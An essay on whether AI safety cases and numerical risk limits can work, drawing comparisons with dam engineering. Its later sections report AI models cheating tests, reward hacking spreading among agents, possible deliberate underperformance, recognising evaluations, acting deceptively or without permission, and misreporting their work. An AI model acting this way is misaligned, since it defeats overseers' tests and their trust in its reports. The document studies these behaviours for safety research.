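Researchers can learn from trying to write a safety case even if they don't succeed. In *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?*, Joshua Clymer expects most of the value to come from helping researchers think more clearly. His example is a problem too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. If the same model handled a million tasks a day, it would misbehave about ten times a day. A researcher who has to explain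 why 10,000 tasks are enough is more likely to notice this problem.

The alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute uses safety cases to plan research. Jacob Pfau explains in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (2025) that the team divides a broad safety claim into smaller problems, which people can work on in parallel through proofs and experiments. One such problem is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids some kinds of behaviour during training so that training cannot reinforce them.

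These benefits don't depend on anyone approving a deployment. Westover's warning about pressure applies once a company also needs the case to get permission.

### When nobody can show that the limit is met

Someone who accepts most of these criticisms can still support requiring safety cases. The burden of proof is on the developer, so a developer that can't put an upper bound on the residual risk has not shown that it meets the risk limit, which is a reason not to deploy.

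The answer depends on who has to prove what. Reclamation's practice for existing dams is different again.

| Plausible range of the risk | Developer must show safety | Regulator must show danger | Reclamation's usual response to an existing dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely below the limit | Deploy, after the ALARP check | Deploy | Look for cheap improvements |
| On both sides of the limit, or with no known upper end | Do not deploy | Deploy | Gather more data, and sometimes lower the reservoir meanwhile |
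| Entirely above the limit | Do not deploy | Do not deploy | Repair the dam or lower the reservoir |

The invented virus scenario belongs in the middle row, with a range of 0.0002 to 20 expected deaths a year that includes the limit of 0.01. Its best estimate was above the limit. But if the developer had to show that its system was safe, even a best estimate below the limit would not have been enough.

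Reclamation can often leave a dam in the middle row in service because people already depend on its water, and because its engineers can learn more by drilling into the foundation or watching the instruments. Nobody yet depends on an undeployed model, so delaying deployment is usually easier. But more testing may not narrow the range if the developer lacks a reliable way to detect scheming.

A new dam with an empty reservoir is a closer comparison. Teton Dam failed while its reservoir was filling for the first time. Just as engineers can fill a reservoir slowly and watch for leaks, a developer can release a model to a few users first. This approach works if small problems appear before large ones, but a scheming model might behave well until it had more access.

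The strict rule would also block many safe systems. If 80% of models in the middle row were safe, a regulator that refused five of them would refuse four safe ones on average. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the unsafe model would do and how much good the safe ones would do. Refusing deployment also doesn't remove the risks of theft and internal use, so the limit would have to cover those too.

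Westover's proposal to keep newer models out of AI research resembles holding a reservoir at a level the dam has already withstood. But unlike a dam owner who lowers a reservoir, an AI developer that holds back has to worry that a rival will move faster. Westover estimates that America leads China by several months, but Lifland thinks safety requires many years. Lifland would therefore use a pause to negotiate with China. He would resume development only if a deal proved impossible and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible.

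## Whether the probabilities can be estimated well enough

A rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer blocks every system whose plausible range of risk includes the limit. The number of systems it blocks depends on how accurately anyone can estimate small probabilities, especially close to the limit.

### How accurate the dam estimates are

The investigators of the Oroville incident called the expert judgment behind most dam estimates "inherently fallible", and other critics think cognitive biases distort it. The Bureau of Reclamation replies that its engineers are judging simple physical events, such as whether a layer of gravel will block moving soil, rather than supplying parameters for a statistical model, where a small error could spoil the predictions.

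Even errors of a factor of two or three, which Reclamation tolerates, can multiply along a chain of events. For the hypothetical dam with the missing filter, four probabilities came from judgment. If each were twice its true value, the final estimate would be 16 times too high.

In 1997 the Bureau of Reclamation hired a student for the summer to compare its early risk estimates with historical dam failures. *Comparison of Failure Modes From Risk Assessment and Historical Data* (Tatalovich, 1998) used the record of dams in the western United States, which had failed 99 times in about 297,000 dam-years.

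| Cause of failure | Historical failures per million dam-years | Average estimate by Reclamation's teams | Estimate divided by history | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water flowing over the dam | 157 | 47 | 0.3 | 16 |
| Foundation | 19 | 1,340 | 71 | 17 |
| Internal erosion | 95 | 32 | 0.3 | 20 |
| Sliding | 6.9 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 5 |
| Structural failure | 35 | 97 | 2.8 | 9 |
| Spillway | 8.9 | 68 | 7.7 | 12 |
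| Earthquake | 6.9 | 185 | 27 | 42 |

Three of the seven averages are within roughly a factor of three of the historical rate, and the worst is 71 times too high. After removing a few outliers, Tatalovich found that the estimates were relatively close to the historical rate.

The gaps don't directly measure error, because the teams were assessing particular dams and had reason to worry about some of them. The historical rates are also uncertain. The earthquake rate corresponds to about two failures, and a team has to allow for severe earthquakes that have not happened yet. The study was also small and dates from the early years of the programme, so it is weak evidence of Reclamation's accuracy today.

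Tatalovich also noticed that none of the risk assessments for earth dams 100 to 300 feet high and built after 1960 included structural failure, although such failures had occurred at a rate of about 6 in 10,000 a year. There may have been good reasons to leave it out for a particular dam.

Even a good historical record can't test the lowest estimates. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 a year should produce about 30 failures in 297,000 dam-years, but a rate of 1 in a million would probably produce none. For levees, the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Incorporating Life Safety in to Planning Studies* (2019) requires planners to closely scrutinise any estimate that puts the yearly chance of a breach at 1 in a million or less when the breach would kill 1,000 people or more. They must do this before deciding whether the risk is tolerable, because the methods for estimating such low probabilities are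 limited. An estimate low enough to meet the illustrative AI limit of 1 in 10 million a year would always require this kind of scrutiny.

### What a run of clean tests can show

AI developers have one advantage over dam engineers, which is that they can try to make a safeguard fail thousands of times without hurting anyone. Suppose a safeguard fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it survives n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

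(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this gives an upper bound of about 3/n, which medical researchers call the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events does not mean the risk is zero.

| Failure rate the developer wants to rule out | Clean trials needed |
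|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A good safeguard can easily fail this kind of test. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) works through a case in which the true failure rate is 0.5% and the tester wants to rule out a rate of 1%. The safeguard has about a 22% chance of getting through the test without a failure. A developer can plan a longer test that permits one failure. Ruling out a 5% failure rate then takes 93 trials instead of 59.

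The chatbot company in the gas attack example claimed that its identity checks, refusals and monitoring miss at most 20%, 5% and 10% of attackers. It could support these claims separately with 14, 59 and 29 trials without a miss, or 102 in total. Together, the safeguards should let through at most 1 attacker in 1,000. To show this directly, the company would need 2,995 attempts against all three at once, all of them failures.

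The separate tests need only about one-thirtieth as many trials, but they give less assurance. If each test has a 5% chance of producing a ceiling that is too low, the chance that at least one of the three is too low can be almost 15%. The company can fix this by extending the tests to 19, 80 and 39 trials, still only 138 in total.

Checking the assumption that the safeguards fail independently takes much more testing. The company would have to test the monitoring on conversations that had already got past the refusals. If the refusals fail 5% of the time, collecting 29 such conversations takes about 580 attempts. If the testers also had to get past the identity checks each time, and succeeded 20% of the time, the company would need about 2,900 attempts, nearly as many as it would need to test everything together.

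The trials also have to resemble real attacks and be independent of one another. Fifty-nine rewordings of one request might all fail for the same reason, so they could amount to little more than one trial. The formula does not account for a model that detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

Counting real attacks can't replace these tests because, by the same formula, the company would need about 30,000 years without a gas attack to support its yearly limit.

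### What software engineers concluded

Engineers faced this problem when aircraft began to rely on software. Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure is 1 in a billion per flight-hour. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its software meets that limit. A thousand computers running day and night would take about 340 years to complete that testing.

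Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method could quantify the reliability of such software without excessive testing. They found that reliability growth models, which predict future failures from the rate at which programmers find and fix faults, didn't solve the problem either.

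They also examined redundancy, in which several teams write separate versions of a program so that if one fails, another may still work. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and fail independently, they fail together in about 1 hour in 100 million. But the teams may make the same mistakes, especially where the task is difficult. A related paper, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argues that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to justify it either. An AI company relies on the same assumption if it multiplies the failure rates of its refusals and its monitoring to estimate how often both fail.

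Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". In 1993 Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini offered the rule of thumb that, if there is no other evidence, a program that has run for a certain time without failing has about an even chance of running for as long again without failing.

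These conclusions apply to extremely low failure rates, but some software has an easier target. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore thinks they should do so where they can, because it helps them show that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable. A company that only follows a standard may overlook further ways to reduce the risk. For the chatbot, testing can easily measure a 5% failure rate for refusals. The difficulty starts when the company combines several such figures into a claim about very rare events.

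### Forecasting rare model behaviour

Developers also want to know about behaviour too rare to show up in an ordinary test. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that reliably measuring a 1 in 100,000 behaviour may take about a million responses. Much rarer behaviour can still matter at the scale of ChatGPT, for which they cite 2.5 billion messages a day.

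Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test. Even a request that a model nearly always refuses has some probability, p, of producing a harmful answer. They estimate this probability for each request in the test and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Among the most dangerous requests, the score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. If ψₙ is the score that only 1 request in n exceeds, then:

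log(1/n) = aψₙ + b

The method fits a line, with parameters a and b, to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to a larger number of requests, n. A test of 900 requests can then be used to forecast the worst of 90,000.

They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all test sizes, 72% of their forecasts for the single worst request were within a factor of ten, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. A simpler comparison method gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

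This is useful, but it assumes that real requests come from the same population as the test requests, and that attackers don't adapt. If someone publishes a new trick for getting around the refusals, the old line no longer applies. A factor of ten is also a large error for a company just under its limit.

Liu and colleagues instead try to make the sampling more efficient. Their program starts many answers at once, pauses them at intervals, copies those that seem to be heading towards the rare behaviour and drops some of the others. It weights the surviving answers so that the final estimate is correct on average. In a test on a very small story-writing model, the best version needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling. A version that used a poor signal to choose which answers to copy needed more than twice as many. Even for the best version, the results of 40 runs varied by more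 than the size of the estimate.

Researchers also need a fair way to compare such methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. The rule also works when a method estimates exactly zero, as often happens when a test finds nothing.

All of this concerns how often a model produces a certain kind of output. To estimate deaths or damage from that frequency, somebody also has to estimate what people will do with the output.

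### From test scores to estimates of harm

SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, has tried to close this gap for cyberattacks by asking experts. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), examined one step of an attack on a large American company, in which a criminal group creates and installs malicious software. Professional forecasters had estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI.

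The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five hacking exercises from Cybench. The fastest human teams had needed 7 minutes for the easiest and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each exercise, the experts assumed it was the hardest one a model could solve and estimated the group's chance of success with that model's help. They wrote down their estimates, discussed them and then revised them.

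The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve all the tasks. But only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood what was being asked. The experts worked in two groups, which came to different conclusions from the same information. One group thought a model able to solve hard exercises would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought the model would add little because real attacks are messier than exercises.

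More exercises of the same kind would not settle that disagreement. The researchers recommend tests that resemble real attacks more closely, and trials that measure how much a model helps people.

In the full project, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, including phishing, ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. They used the method described earlier to estimate the number of attackers, their attempts, their success rates and the damage in three cases: without AI, with the AI of the time, and with a model that could solve the hardest tasks they had selected from two sets of hacking exercises.

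The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to make about 50 estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, and give a range and a reason for each estimate. Doing this for all nine scenarios would have taken far too long, so the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts and produce estimates for the others. One human expert then checked these estimates for implausible values.

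In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of the time raised the expected damage. The results also show how fragile such estimates can be:

- On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.
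- In the other two scenarios, AI seemed to reduce the risk. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who gave much narrower ranges than the estimates without AI had.
- One human expert gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently having overlooked the starting value.
- The human experts' uncertainty grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, so their estimates were least certain for the systems that would matter most.

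Better data would help, but attackers rarely describe their failures and victims often keep quiet, so even the estimates for attacks without AI are doubtful. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They publish the numbers so that experts can see precisely where they disagree.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) built on this method to translate companies' thresholds into expected harm. For cyberattacks, it starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central estimate. The global figure includes spending on defence, while the FBI's excludes unreported losses, so a limit on the increase in damage would mean very different things depending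 on which figure is used.

Anterola and colleagues chose the remaining cyber figures themselves, as illustrations. For biological weapons, they concluded that there was too little evidence to support any number, and listed what was missing instead.

Some companies have estimated the biological risk anyway. The highest figure implied by Anthropic's estimate for new biological weapons, described earlier, is 400 times the lowest. A range that wide can show that a risk deserves attention, but a developer could hardly use it to choose between two levels of protection.

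There is no agreed method for estimating these probabilities. Jackson and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it, and that experts don't agree on what qualifies. Ziosi and colleagues write that researchers have hardly studied when expert judgment is appropriate for frontier AI. They also warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is.

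### A laboratory trial with novices

Researchers can sometimes replace an expert's guess with a measurement. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices on a core set of tasks in a real laboratory, which stood in for the work of making a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

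This study measures one factor in a risk estimate, the increase in a novice's chance of success. It is better evidence than a benchmark score because the participants had to do the physical work. Experts might have expected a larger increase based on the models' benchmark scores.

But with so few participants, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. A standard calculation from the two completion rates gives a 95% range from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. The chatbot company's safety case depended on an increase of no more than 0.8 points. If about 5% of novices succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 25,000 people to have a good chance of detecting an increase that small. A trial with a harder task could need far fewer people. If nobody in the group with AI succeeded, 373 participants in that group would be enough to rule out a success rate above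 0.8%.

The result also applies only to the models that the participants used. A laboratory trial takes months to run and analyse, and developers release new models in the meantime. Anthropic now treats several newer models as having reached its lower biological threshold. The trial's result is a useful starting point for estimating the effect of newer models, but a developer can't use it as evidence that those models are safe.

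Even a perfect trial wouldn't show how many people want to make a weapon, how well they would do over a year instead of a few weeks, or whether they would use the weapon if they succeeded.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Every estimate so far assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), point out that for very small probabilities this assumption can matter more than anything in the calculation. The full probability of a disaster is:

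P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the chatbot company's safety case puts the risk at exactly its limit, 0.0001 gas attacks a year. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the case is badly wrong, and that the safeguards then achieve nothing, so the risk returns to 0.08. The expected number of attacks is:

0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.000095 + 0.004 ≈ 0.0041 a year

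The possibility of a flaw adds 0.004, which is forty times the limit. At 10 deaths per attack, that is 0.04 expected deaths a year, or eight times what the company allows for all its dangers together. Making the safeguards look ten times better within the same argument would reduce only the first term, which is already tiny. To keep the second term alone below the limit, the chance of a serious flaw would have to be below 1 in 800, so the company would have to be about 99.9% sure of its case.

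Experts do make mistakes of this kind. One of the paper's examples is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction, an error that perfect arithmetic would not have corrected.

The 5% in the example is invented, and nobody has enough experience with AI safety cases to say how often they are badly wrong. A flaw might also be harmless. For instance, if the company had overestimated the number of attackers, the real risk would be lower than it claimed. If a typical flaw made the risk only ten times higher, a 5% chance of one would raise the expected risk by less than half the limit.

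The company can reduce the second term. It can add protection that would still work if the rest of the case were wrong, such as a check by sellers of the necessary chemicals. If this stopped nine attacks in ten, it would cut the extra risk from 0.004 to 0.0004 attacks a year. The company can also develop a second argument for the same conclusion. If each argument had a 5% chance of being badly wrong, and the flaws were unrelated, both would be wrong 0.25% of the time. This would still add 0.0002 attacks a year, twice the limit. The added risk would probably be higher, because the same people might write both arguments and overlook the same facts.

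Aviation avoids much of this problem because airlines have flown so many hours that passengers don't have to rely only on the designers' argument that the planes are safe. AI companies can build up a similar record for common, minor failures, but they have none for catastrophes, and getting one would require catastrophes to happen.

### What the four views conclude

Supporters of a risk limit can accept all this and still want a limit. They would use numerical estimates where the likely error is small compared with the gap between the estimate and the limit. The work of Anterola and colleagues suggests this may be possible for cyberattacks but not yet for biological weapons. The flawed-argument calculation is, however, a reason against setting very low limits and then claiming to meet them by calculation. A company that did so would need a large safety buffer or an explicit allowance for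 being wrong.

Developers who prefer capability thresholds see the same evidence as a reason to rely on what they can measure. Testing refusals takes dozens of trials, while estimating deaths requires guesses about attackers. But the two groups of experts in SaferAI's pilot saw the same tasks and disagreed about the danger. Anyone who sets a capability threshold has to take a side in that disagreement, and may not say so or give a reason.

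A safety case would at least show such choices openly, because a reviewer could see that one figure came from 59 trials and another from the opinions of seven people. However, the calculation by Ord and his colleagues applies most directly to safety cases, because it is about the chance that a persuasive argument is wrong. A careful reviewer might therefore accept a case for a risk of 1 in 100 but not a similar case for 1 in a million without independent evidence for the lower figure.

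The sceptics conclude that no developer can yet show that a dangerous system meets a strict limit. For a limit like 1 in 10 million a year, the work on aircraft software strongly supports them, and AI developers understand their models less well than programmers understand their code. Their argument is weaker for harms that are more frequent and less severe. The coding agent had an estimated 1 in 50 chance each year of disabling a hospital's records, and a developer with many such customers would soon have enough incidents to check that estimate.

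## Whether a case stays valid when the system and its attackers adapt

A developer with many hospital customers could check its estimate against real incidents, but only if next year's agent behaves like this year's. Dam engineers make a similar assumption with better reason, because floods and embankments are more stable than AI systems and the people who attack them. An attacker, unlike a flood, can look for weak points, and an AI system may behave better when it is being tested. Dam engineers still face milder forms of most of the resulting problems.

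### Attackers look for the weakest point

The frequency of attacks on a system depends partly on its defences, whereas the frequency of floods or earthquakes stays the same whatever engineers do to a dam. If a company strengthens one safeguard, attackers can move to a less protected part of the system.

Suppose the chatbot company sells access through a website, a phone app and a direct connection for programmers. Its safeguards fail against 1% of attackers on the website and the app, but 10% on the direct connection. If attackers chose a route at random, 4% would get through, but if they knew which route was weakest and used it, 10% would. Halving the failure rate on the website and the app would reduce the 4% to about 3.7% and leave the 10% unchanged.

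The company may not know which route is weakest. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Methods for anticipating misuse are also immature, because what a model can do depends on the prompts, tools and other software that people combine with it. A new version can also introduce a weakness. OpenAI found that its two GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, so it changed which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that this only partly solved the problem.

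Water seeps through whichever cracks the grout missed, so dam engineers look for the worst path through the rock as well as its average quality. Unlike water, an attacker could choose the dam with the worst crack, or wait until the instruments are out of service. Dam agencies have treated that danger separately. For example, an old draft of the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' dam-safety regulation covered terrorism in a security chapter, which had its own risk assessment method for dams. An AI developer can't set deliberate attacks aside in this way, because misuse is one of the main dangers its safety case has to cover.

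### A model may recognise a test

According to Mowshowitz's summary of OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness (recognising when it is being tested) than GPT-6 Astra had in September. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, found such signs in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also often understood that it was being tested.

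A model that recognises a test may behave just as well elsewhere, but a clean test result can no longer show that it does. In the previous section, 59 independent trials without a failure were enough to rule out a failure rate above 5%. If the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the trials it does not recognise count towards the 59.

| Trials in which the model recognises the test | Informative trials out of 59 | Upper bound on the failure rate in real use |
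|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 5% |
| 41% | 35 | 8% |
| 90% | 6 | 39% |
| All | 0 | No bound |

In the second row, the developer could get back to 5% by running 100 trials instead of 59, but no number of trials would help in the last row. The developer also can't be sure which row applies, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra sometimes did this. He expects future Astra models to recognise every test unless OpenAI changes course. That is a lot to conclude from two versions, though the trend is in the wrong direction.

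OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A drop that large may well reflect a real improvement. But on 9 September, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and told readers to consider the findings on evaluation awareness as well.

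Evaluation awareness could also distort tests of what a model can do. GPT-6.2's scores on some biology tests fell slightly, and Mowshowitz worried that the model might be underperforming on purpose, although he based this more on a general concern than on evidence from these tests. A model that did this could score below a capability threshold, so its developer would not add the safeguards that threshold requires.

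A model can also inflate its scores by cheating. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden strategies. METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. The same test runs could support quite different estimates of the model's ability, depending on how METR detected and counted the cheating.

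In its long-term risk estimates for dams, the Bureau of Reclamation normally assumes that operators open the gates when the reservoir reaches a set level and read critical instruments on schedule. Staff may follow these rules more carefully in a week when they expect an inspection, so inspectors can look at the records for the rest of the year. An AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and its developer can similarly compare its behaviour in tests with a sample of its ordinary work.

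### One agent's failure can spread to others

Companies increasingly use AI agents in teams that read and build on one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether cheating spreads in such teams. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass it. He told them not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete.

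When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which showed each teammate's earlier code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. The cheating rate was 94% among agents that saw the check had accepted a teammate's cheat, and 4% among those that saw only honest work.

Catching the cheats gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected work stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents who saw it cheated anyway. A developer could correctly state in a safety case that its reviewer catches 99% of cheats and still be badly wrong about how often its agents cheat.

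Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheating agent in each, and removed the labels that showed whether work had passed. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share ended at 12%.

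Given these results, a calculation that assumes independence can greatly underestimate the risk. If four agents each cheat 7% of the time, independently, the chance that all four cheat on the same problem is 0.07⁴, or about 1 in 42,000. But if an automatic check accepts any cheat, and each of the other agents sees it and copies it 94% of the time, the chance rises to about 21%, almost 9,000 times higher. The 21% figure is only a rough guide because it combines results from different experiments.

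Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and four-fifths of the agents used one small OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. A developer therefore can't copy these percentages into its own safety case, but if it has tested its agents only one at a time, it also can't assume that its own teams of agents would do better.

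Links between failure modes make a dam's estimated total risk slightly too high, but they make an AI developer's estimate too low if the developer multiplies the failure rates of its safeguards.

Links can also turn many small accidents into one large one. Suppose ten hospitals use the same AI agent, and at each hospital the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a failure that kills 10 people. Each hospital is exactly on Reclamation's limit line. If the failures are independent, all ten are extremely unlikely to happen in the same year. But if one bad update would cause all ten, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of 100 deaths, ten times what the line allows for that many. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 a year in both cases.

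Reclamation tracks the risk of each reservoir separately and doesn't add up the risks of all the dams on a river, or the risks to a city where two rivers meet. This is usually reasonable for dams, although a failing dam can send a flood into the next one downstream. An AI developer should instead apply the limit to everything a single fault could affect, which may include every customer using the same model.

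### New versions and tools create new failure modes

A safety case for an AI system can go out of date within weeks. In early September 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model. By the end of the month, the company had cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) reports that in internal tests the new model had acted deceptively, taken actions without permission and failed to report accurately what it had done. A safety case for the first version would have been poor evidence that the second was safe.

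GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. It was the first model released outside the company to reach OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement, so OpenAI had to consider dangers that its earlier products had not posed to the same degree. The model was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Such a change in the probability of an old failure mode could make a risk estimate wrong even if the list of failure modes was complete.

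A system can change without retraining. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several other changes that could invalidate old evidence, including new data, new tools and updates to the software around the model. Even the wording of the instructions can matter. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents worked alone without having seen anyone else's work. When their instructions explained that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group whose instructions left out that sentence.

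For dams, the Bureau of Reclamation's rule on risk neutrality covers such changes, including any change to a dam's standing operating procedure. The agency also tells review teams to take a fresh look at each dam instead of just agreeing with earlier reviews. Different teams may then list different threats, which Reclamation considers useful because together they identify more dangers. Oroville showed that repeated reviews can still miss or dismiss important threats. AI developers have far less time to find such threats, since only about eleven weeks separated GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra.

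### Tests can cause harm

Dam engineers sometimes have to drill into an embankment to find out whether it is safe, but drilling can fracture the soil, start erosion or contaminate the filters that are supposed to stop erosion. *Updates to USACE Drilling Guidance ER 1110-1-1807* (Terry and Fontaine, 2023) says there are many examples of poor investigation methods damaging dams and levees. FERC therefore requires a written plan before anyone drills in an embankment dam it regulates. The Army Corps also has a drilling regulation, and its primary purpose is to prevent this kind of damage, according to *Drilling and Invasive Activities at Dams and Levees* (Fontaine, 2024).

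The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 also happened during testing, and OpenAI later drew on it to design the test of unauthorised actions described above. An AI test can harm an organisation that has no connection with the system, whereas drilling mostly endangers the dam and the people below it. A developer could copy FERC by writing a plan before each dangerous test, stating what the model could reach, who could be hurt and who has the authority to stop the test. The developer should also count the risk from testing towards its total risk limit.

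Making tests safer can make them less informative. A model in a sealed environment with fake files can do little damage, but the test may be easy to recognise. Giving the model real tools and network access makes the test more realistic, and so better evidence of how the model would behave in use, but also more dangerous if the model misbehaves.

### Dams change too

These differences between AI and dams are easy to exaggerate. A risk estimate for a dam can also go out of date, even if nobody rebuilds the dam. The dam, its gates and its drains deteriorate with age, and more people may move into the valley below. Operators also make mistakes and sometimes depart from procedures.

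Dam engineers also work with systems that change from week to week, during construction and repair. The Bureau of Reclamation doesn't rely on its risk limit during construction, partly because yearly frequencies don't fit the events that matter. For example, an excavation at the foot of a dam reaches its deepest point only once, at a time the builders choose.

The main purpose of the analysis during construction is to find the biggest threats, which may not be obvious. For a finished dam, engineers usually know the main weaknesses before they estimate any probabilities. The team may repeat the review at several points in the design and may plan for unusually severe conditions. For example, the size of a 100-year flood is uncertain, and Reclamation suggests that planning for a very high estimate of it can be better than planning for an average estimate of the 1,000-year flood.

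An AI model that its developer updates every few weeks is rather like a dam that is always under construction. If developers followed Reclamation's practice for dams under construction, they would use risk estimates mainly to compare release plans, and would not treat an estimate below the limit as permission to release. They would also plan for the most skilled attackers they might plausibly face that month.

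This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a numerical limit to decide whether a model is safe. Construction on a dam eventually ends, and the long-term limit then becomes useful again. To use a yearly limit in the same way, a developer would probably have to keep the model, its tools and its instructions fixed long enough to collect evidence about them. Few companies would want to do that while their competitors were releasing new models every month or two.

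### Keeping a safety case up to date

In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Carlan, Gomez and colleagues propose a partly automated system for revising a safety case as the AI changes. They use safety performance indicators, an idea borrowed from self-driving cars. Each indicator is a measurement linked to a particular claim, and it shows whether that claim still holds. The researchers acknowledge that the original argument could be wrong, especially about severe risks, and updating a bad argument will not necessarily fix it.

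*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* develops a similar idea of a "living" safety case, in which developers set alert thresholds for their indicators, compare each version with the one before, date all their evidence and keep a way to return to an earlier version. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restore last month's version much faster than a dam owner can rebuild a spillway. Comparing each version only with the previous one has the weakness described earlier for marginal risk, so the company should also compare it with the original limit.

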